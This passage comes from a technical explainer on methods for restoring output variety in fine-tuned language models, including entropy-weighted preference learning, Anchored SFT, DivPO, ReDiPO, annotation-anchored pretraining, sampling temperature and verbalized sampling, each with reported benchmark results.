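Doubling the whole KL penalty weakens the effect of the reward but keeps the reference model's bias toward certain responses. Doubling only the entropy weight weakens both, so it can counteract a loss of variety that SFT caused.

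Slocum and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the HH-RLHF preference data. They paired three measures of variety with three of quality, giving nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with a higher sampling temperature on all nine, and on six it also beat three methods that exclude unlikely tokens during sampling. On hard grade-school math problems with 128 attempts each, a related model beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's probabilities less well calibrated than before preference training, while a higher entropy weight improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

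Quality still falls as the entropy weight rises. In theory, $\alpha = 1$ would match the raters' preferences, but Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between 1 and its value in ordinary DPO. At the optimum, the method raises each complete answer's probability under DPO to the power $\beta/\alpha$, which preserves the ranking of answers. But far more texts are nonsensical than sensible, so the combined probability of nonsense can grow even if each nonsensical text stays unlikely. The good results may therefore depend partly on stopping training well before the optimum.

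### Anchors for supervised fine-tuning

An entropy term in preference training can do little about answers that SFT has already made very rare, as in the Olmo 3 Think model. Ordinary SFT has no penalty for leaving the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add one:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]\big]$$

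The weight $w(y)$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the example answer, treated as a constant. It comes from an earlier method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and reduces the influence of examples that are very unlikely under the model. The second term keeps the model close to a fixed anchor, typically the base model, with $\lambda$ set to 0.05.

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that it measures whether the new model still does what was likely under the old one, whereas the usual direction measures whether the new model does things that were unlikely under the old one. Suppose the base model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and tuning cuts this to 0.001% without changing the relative proportions of the other answers. The divergence is 0.83 in this direction and 0.11 in the usual one. If the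 answer becomes rarer still, the first figure keeps growing while the second hardly changes.

The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with Llama 2 7B for the medical tests and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics.

| Training | Medical | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 29.2% | 27.8% |
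| Anchored SFT | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The anchor did not help ordinary SFT, so the gain came from combining it with the weights. With 30,000 mathematics examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored slightly higher without the anchor (27.7%) than with it (27.2%). These scores don't measure variety. The direction of the penalty should help keep less common answers, but the weights favour answers that are already likely, which could narrow the range.

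Mixing pretraining text into tuning is an older way to preserve what the base model learned. InstructGPT's developers added the pretraining objective to the reinforcement learning stage with a weight of $\gamma$:

$$J(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the shared objective. The extra term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, and it greatly reduced the declines in reading comprehension and translation. But it applies to web pages and books, not to answers to users' prompts, so a model could still predict many kinds of story well and write only one kind when a user asks for a story. Developers still use this approach in other forms, often called rehearsal. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) includes, for comparison, a version in which examples of the abilities to be preserved make up 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning budget.

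### Preferring rare good answers

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change the preference pairs. A common way to build pairs is to sample several answers, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, also considers how rare each answer is:

1. Sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
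2. Put the answers near the top of the reward range in a good pool and those near the bottom in a poor pool. A threshold $\rho$ sets the size of the pools. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the good pool starts at 7 and the poor pool ends at 3.
3. Prefer the rarest answer in the good pool and reject the most common answer in the poor pool.
4. Train on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by a language-model judge. When $\rho$ is 0%, the method is the same as pairing the best answer with the worst.

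Lanchantin and colleagues asked models for random personas and measured what share of the names, cities and occupations were unique. The average was 24% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on newly sampled answers, it was 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO. DivPO's true improvement over the original model is probably larger, because fewer than half of the original model's 10,000 personas had the required format, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

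The model also listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, the DivPO lists were 74.6% more varied than the DPO lists, and their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO lists for that title had the same average reward but contained 58 different words, none of which appeared more than five times.

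The gain was much smaller in full stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a paragraph from each list, and the stories based on DivPO lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO lists. Their reward was 2% lower. A count of distinct words doesn't show whether the plots differed more.

DivPO can only choose among answers the model being trained still produces. If earlier tuning has made a kind of answer so rare that it never appears in the pool, DivPO cannot bring it back.

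### ReDiPO

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, take the missing answers from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, builds preference pairs as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the tuned model.
2. Ask the tuned model to rewrite each base answer in its own style while keeping the subject.
3. Remove unsafe answers, using a language model as judge. Then remove answers whose reward for following the instruction is more than 15% below the average for the tuned model's answers.
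4. Drop any prompt with fewer than ten answers left, or fewer than two from the base model.
5. Score how different each remaining answer is from the one most like it.
6. Pair answers with similar rewards and prefer the more distinctive one.
7. Keep the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the largest difference in distinctiveness, limiting how often any answer appears, and train the tuned model on them with ordinary DPO.

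The score in step 5 uses the similarity between embeddings:

$$D(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

An answer with a similarity of 0.95 to one other answer in the pool scores only 0.05, even if it differs from all the rest. An answer whose closest match has a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.60. The rule therefore discourages near-copies as well as answers that resemble the average.

#### Why the roughness does not return

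DPO pushes a model towards whatever the preferred answers have in common. If developers marked raw base-model answers as preferred, the model would learn the base model's habits, such as rambling or ignoring the question, along with its ideas. Rewriting gives both answers in a pair much the same style, and matching their rewards removes most of the difference in quality, so the answers differ mainly in content. ReDiPO is not a pull-back, because the weights never move directly towards the base model's, and it is not a reference reset either.

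Rewriting can lose the content it is meant to preserve. One author checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found that they kept the subject at least partly in 93% of cases for OLMo 3 7B, 87% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70% for Qwen3-4B.

#### Results and cost

Samuel and colleagues trained these three models on about 5,500 prompts for open questions, brainstorming and creative writing. The table gives the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench. The last column is ReDiPO's gain divided by the gap between the base and tuned models.

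| Model | Base | Tuned | More DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 62% |

Some of the base models' distinct answers are bad, so closing the whole gap would not be a sensible goal. When prompted for a monster for a game set underground, the tuned Qwen model described a translucent child spirit all ten times. After ReDiPO, its monsters included a watcher made of broken glass, a stone spider and an obsidian guard, although at least one still existed because of a lost child.

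DivPO's poor result here doesn't contradict its earlier success, because Lanchantin and colleagues trained with it separately for personas and for keyword lists, while Samuel and colleagues used a general set of prompts and their own implementation.

ReDiPO reduced performance little, if measurably, on OLMo. On Llama, accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, and on Qwen, a conversation score out of 10 fell from 7.45 to 7.04. The margins of error are wide enough that either drop could be chance. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell slightly on all three models, for example from 22.5% to 19.2% on Llama. The base models had complied with 41% to 55% of these requests, so ReDiPO brought back their content without bringing back their tendency to comply with harmful requests.

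DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred answer, lacks these precautions. Qwen trained with DDPO on human-written stories gave 6.83 distinct answers, compared with 5.88 with ReDiPO on the same prompts. But its conversation score was 5.29 versus 7.38 with ReDiPO, and 29.6% of harmful requests succeeded versus 7.5%.

#### Ablations

Samuel and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on OLMo.

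| Version | Distinct answers | Conversation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned model before ReDiPO | 5.57 | 6.92 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 5.76 | 6.96 |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 6.81 |
| No limit on the difference in reward | 7.18 | 6.89 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 6.71 |
| Full method | 7.43 | 7.05 |

Choosing pairs by distinctiveness accounts for nearly all the gain, and rewriting for almost half of it. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the quality filter and the reward limit protect quality. The conversation scores fit that conclusion but are weak evidence, because each has a margin of error of about 0.35.

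All of these versions use the base model's answers. Building the pairs only from the tuned model's own 16 answers, with the same measure of distinctiveness, would show how much the base model contributes. The gain might be nearly as large without it. The experiments also used small models, trained only a small set of added weights and measured variety in one way.

### Planning an answer before writing it

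Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start earlier, with pretraining. They divide writing an answer into choosing what to write about and then writing it:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $z$ is a short plan, $R$ is the distribution over plans and $Q$ is the distribution over answers that follow a given plan. Developers want tuning to improve $Q$. But SFT also narrows $R$, because example answers usually cover a smaller range of subjects than the pretraining text. Annotation-anchored training tries to change only $Q$:

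1. Before pretraining, a language model labels each passage of text with tags for features such as topic, setting, people and places. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. For SFT, the developer adds tags to each example answer. The model learns to write the answer from the prompt and the tags, but the tags themselves are left out of the loss, so SFT does not directly train the model to prefer them.
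3. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates tags and then an answer that follows them. The user sees only the answer.

When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", one such model produced tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then wrote a story that included him.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes and applied SFT to each. A judge model labelled eight features of each story written for this prompt, such as its genre and location. The table gives the average entropy of these labels; higher entropy means more varied stories.

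| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT reduced entropy by 1.68 and the new method reduced it by 0.26. This is the reported sixfold improvement, and it is the best of the three results. The same calculation gives ratios of 3.7 for the smallest model and 2.3 for the middle one. At every size, the new method's accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT's.

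The model has to generate tags for the method to work, since without them variety was close to that of ordinary SFT. The pretraining step matters too, though perhaps less than Springer and colleagues suggest. When they added tags only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, about 40% of the way from ordinary SFT to the full method.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on about 200,000 short stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, narrower data led to less varied stories, which supports the link between SFT data and lost variety in the Olmo 3 models. Annotation-anchored models were much less sensitive to the number of topics, and limiting the types of character in the data had almost no effect on them.

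The main drawback is that developers must label the pretraining text and train a new base model. The tags also replaced some ordinary text, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens. The tests did not go beyond SFT, so it is unclear whether later preference training would narrow the choice of tags. The same language model wrote the tags and judged the stories, so the measure of variety may favour the kinds of difference that this model labels.

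#### Larger models can lose more

Springer and colleagues also compared released base models with their tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size. NoveltyBench had already found that larger tuned models often produce less variety.

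The proposed explanation is that larger models fit the narrow SFT data more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fit the data better wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples. However, entropy fell by 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 across the three sizes after ordinary SFT, so the loss did not increase steadily with size. The evidence from the released models is stronger, but their developers may not have tuned every size in the same way.

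### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. At temperature $T$, the sampling software raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For a choice that depends on one token, raising the temperature can undo the sharpening exactly. If tuning with a beta of 0.1 has turned a 60% preference into 98.3%, a temperature of 10 restores the 60%. That setting is unusable for ordinary text. Suppose that at each step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. Even at a temperature of 1.4, the chance of picking an unsuitable token rises to 9% per step, so at least one will probably appear within ten tokens.

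The stories that Slocum and colleagues sampled at this temperature were more varied than usual, but one of them broke down into fragments of computer code. In other experiments, a higher temperature restored some kinds of variety but not others. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), raising the temperature to 2.6 helped a model solve more programming problems within 100 attempts, but its solutions were still less varied in structure than those of a model fine-tuned for variety. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 made an OLMo model's text as varied as its training data, but the text was a poorer match for that data in other ways.

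Sometimes temperature has almost no effect. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a notable change for only one of the models tested, an OLMo model that had been through SFT. Temperature changes how often a model samples its less likely tokens. It can't add a plot to which the model now assigns almost no probability, and many different wordings can express the same plot.

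### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for typicality bias, prompts a model for a set of answers instead of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program can then pick one joke at random according to the stated probabilities. When a model writes several answers in one reply, it can use the earlier ones as context and avoid repeating them. Similarly, the tuned models that West and Potts tested spread ten random numbers more evenly when they gave all ten at once.

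*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this prompt with several training methods on short stories. Its own method, also called PRISM, fine-tunes a model on several different good answers to each prompt and adds random noise to some of the model's inputs, so that different noise leads to different answers. (It is unrelated to the PRISM conversations used to test Olmo 3.) GEM is a version of SFT that encourages higher entropy. Variety is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, multiplied by 100, and language models scored quality out of 100.

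| Method | Qwen2.5-7B variety | Quality | Llama 3.1 8B variety | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| GEM | 42.3 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 46.1 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

Verbalized sampling increased variety about as much as the best training methods and didn't lower quality. The trained models wrote better stories, but part of that advantage came from training on other models' answers, since even ordinary SFT raised quality. The comparison didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show how much of the lost variety the methods restored.

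The stated probabilities may contribute little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. A small model also can't reliably turn a stated distribution into matching samples. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), verbalized sampling brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers at most 12% closer to the target distribution, while choosing the best single temperature brought them 13% closer. According to the paper, the method's inventors tested much larger models and found that its benefits grew with size.

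Prompting tuned models for variety did not make them as varied as the base model in the experiments that included one. When Springer and colleagues asked tuned models to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, the stories were still less varied than the base model's. Samuel and colleagues also found that asking for diverse answers was much less effective than ReDiPO.

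A list also takes longer to generate, which matters if the user wants one long story and the model has to write five. It can prevent repetition only within a conversation. If the model tends to write the same five jokes about coffee, people who ask for five will get the same list.
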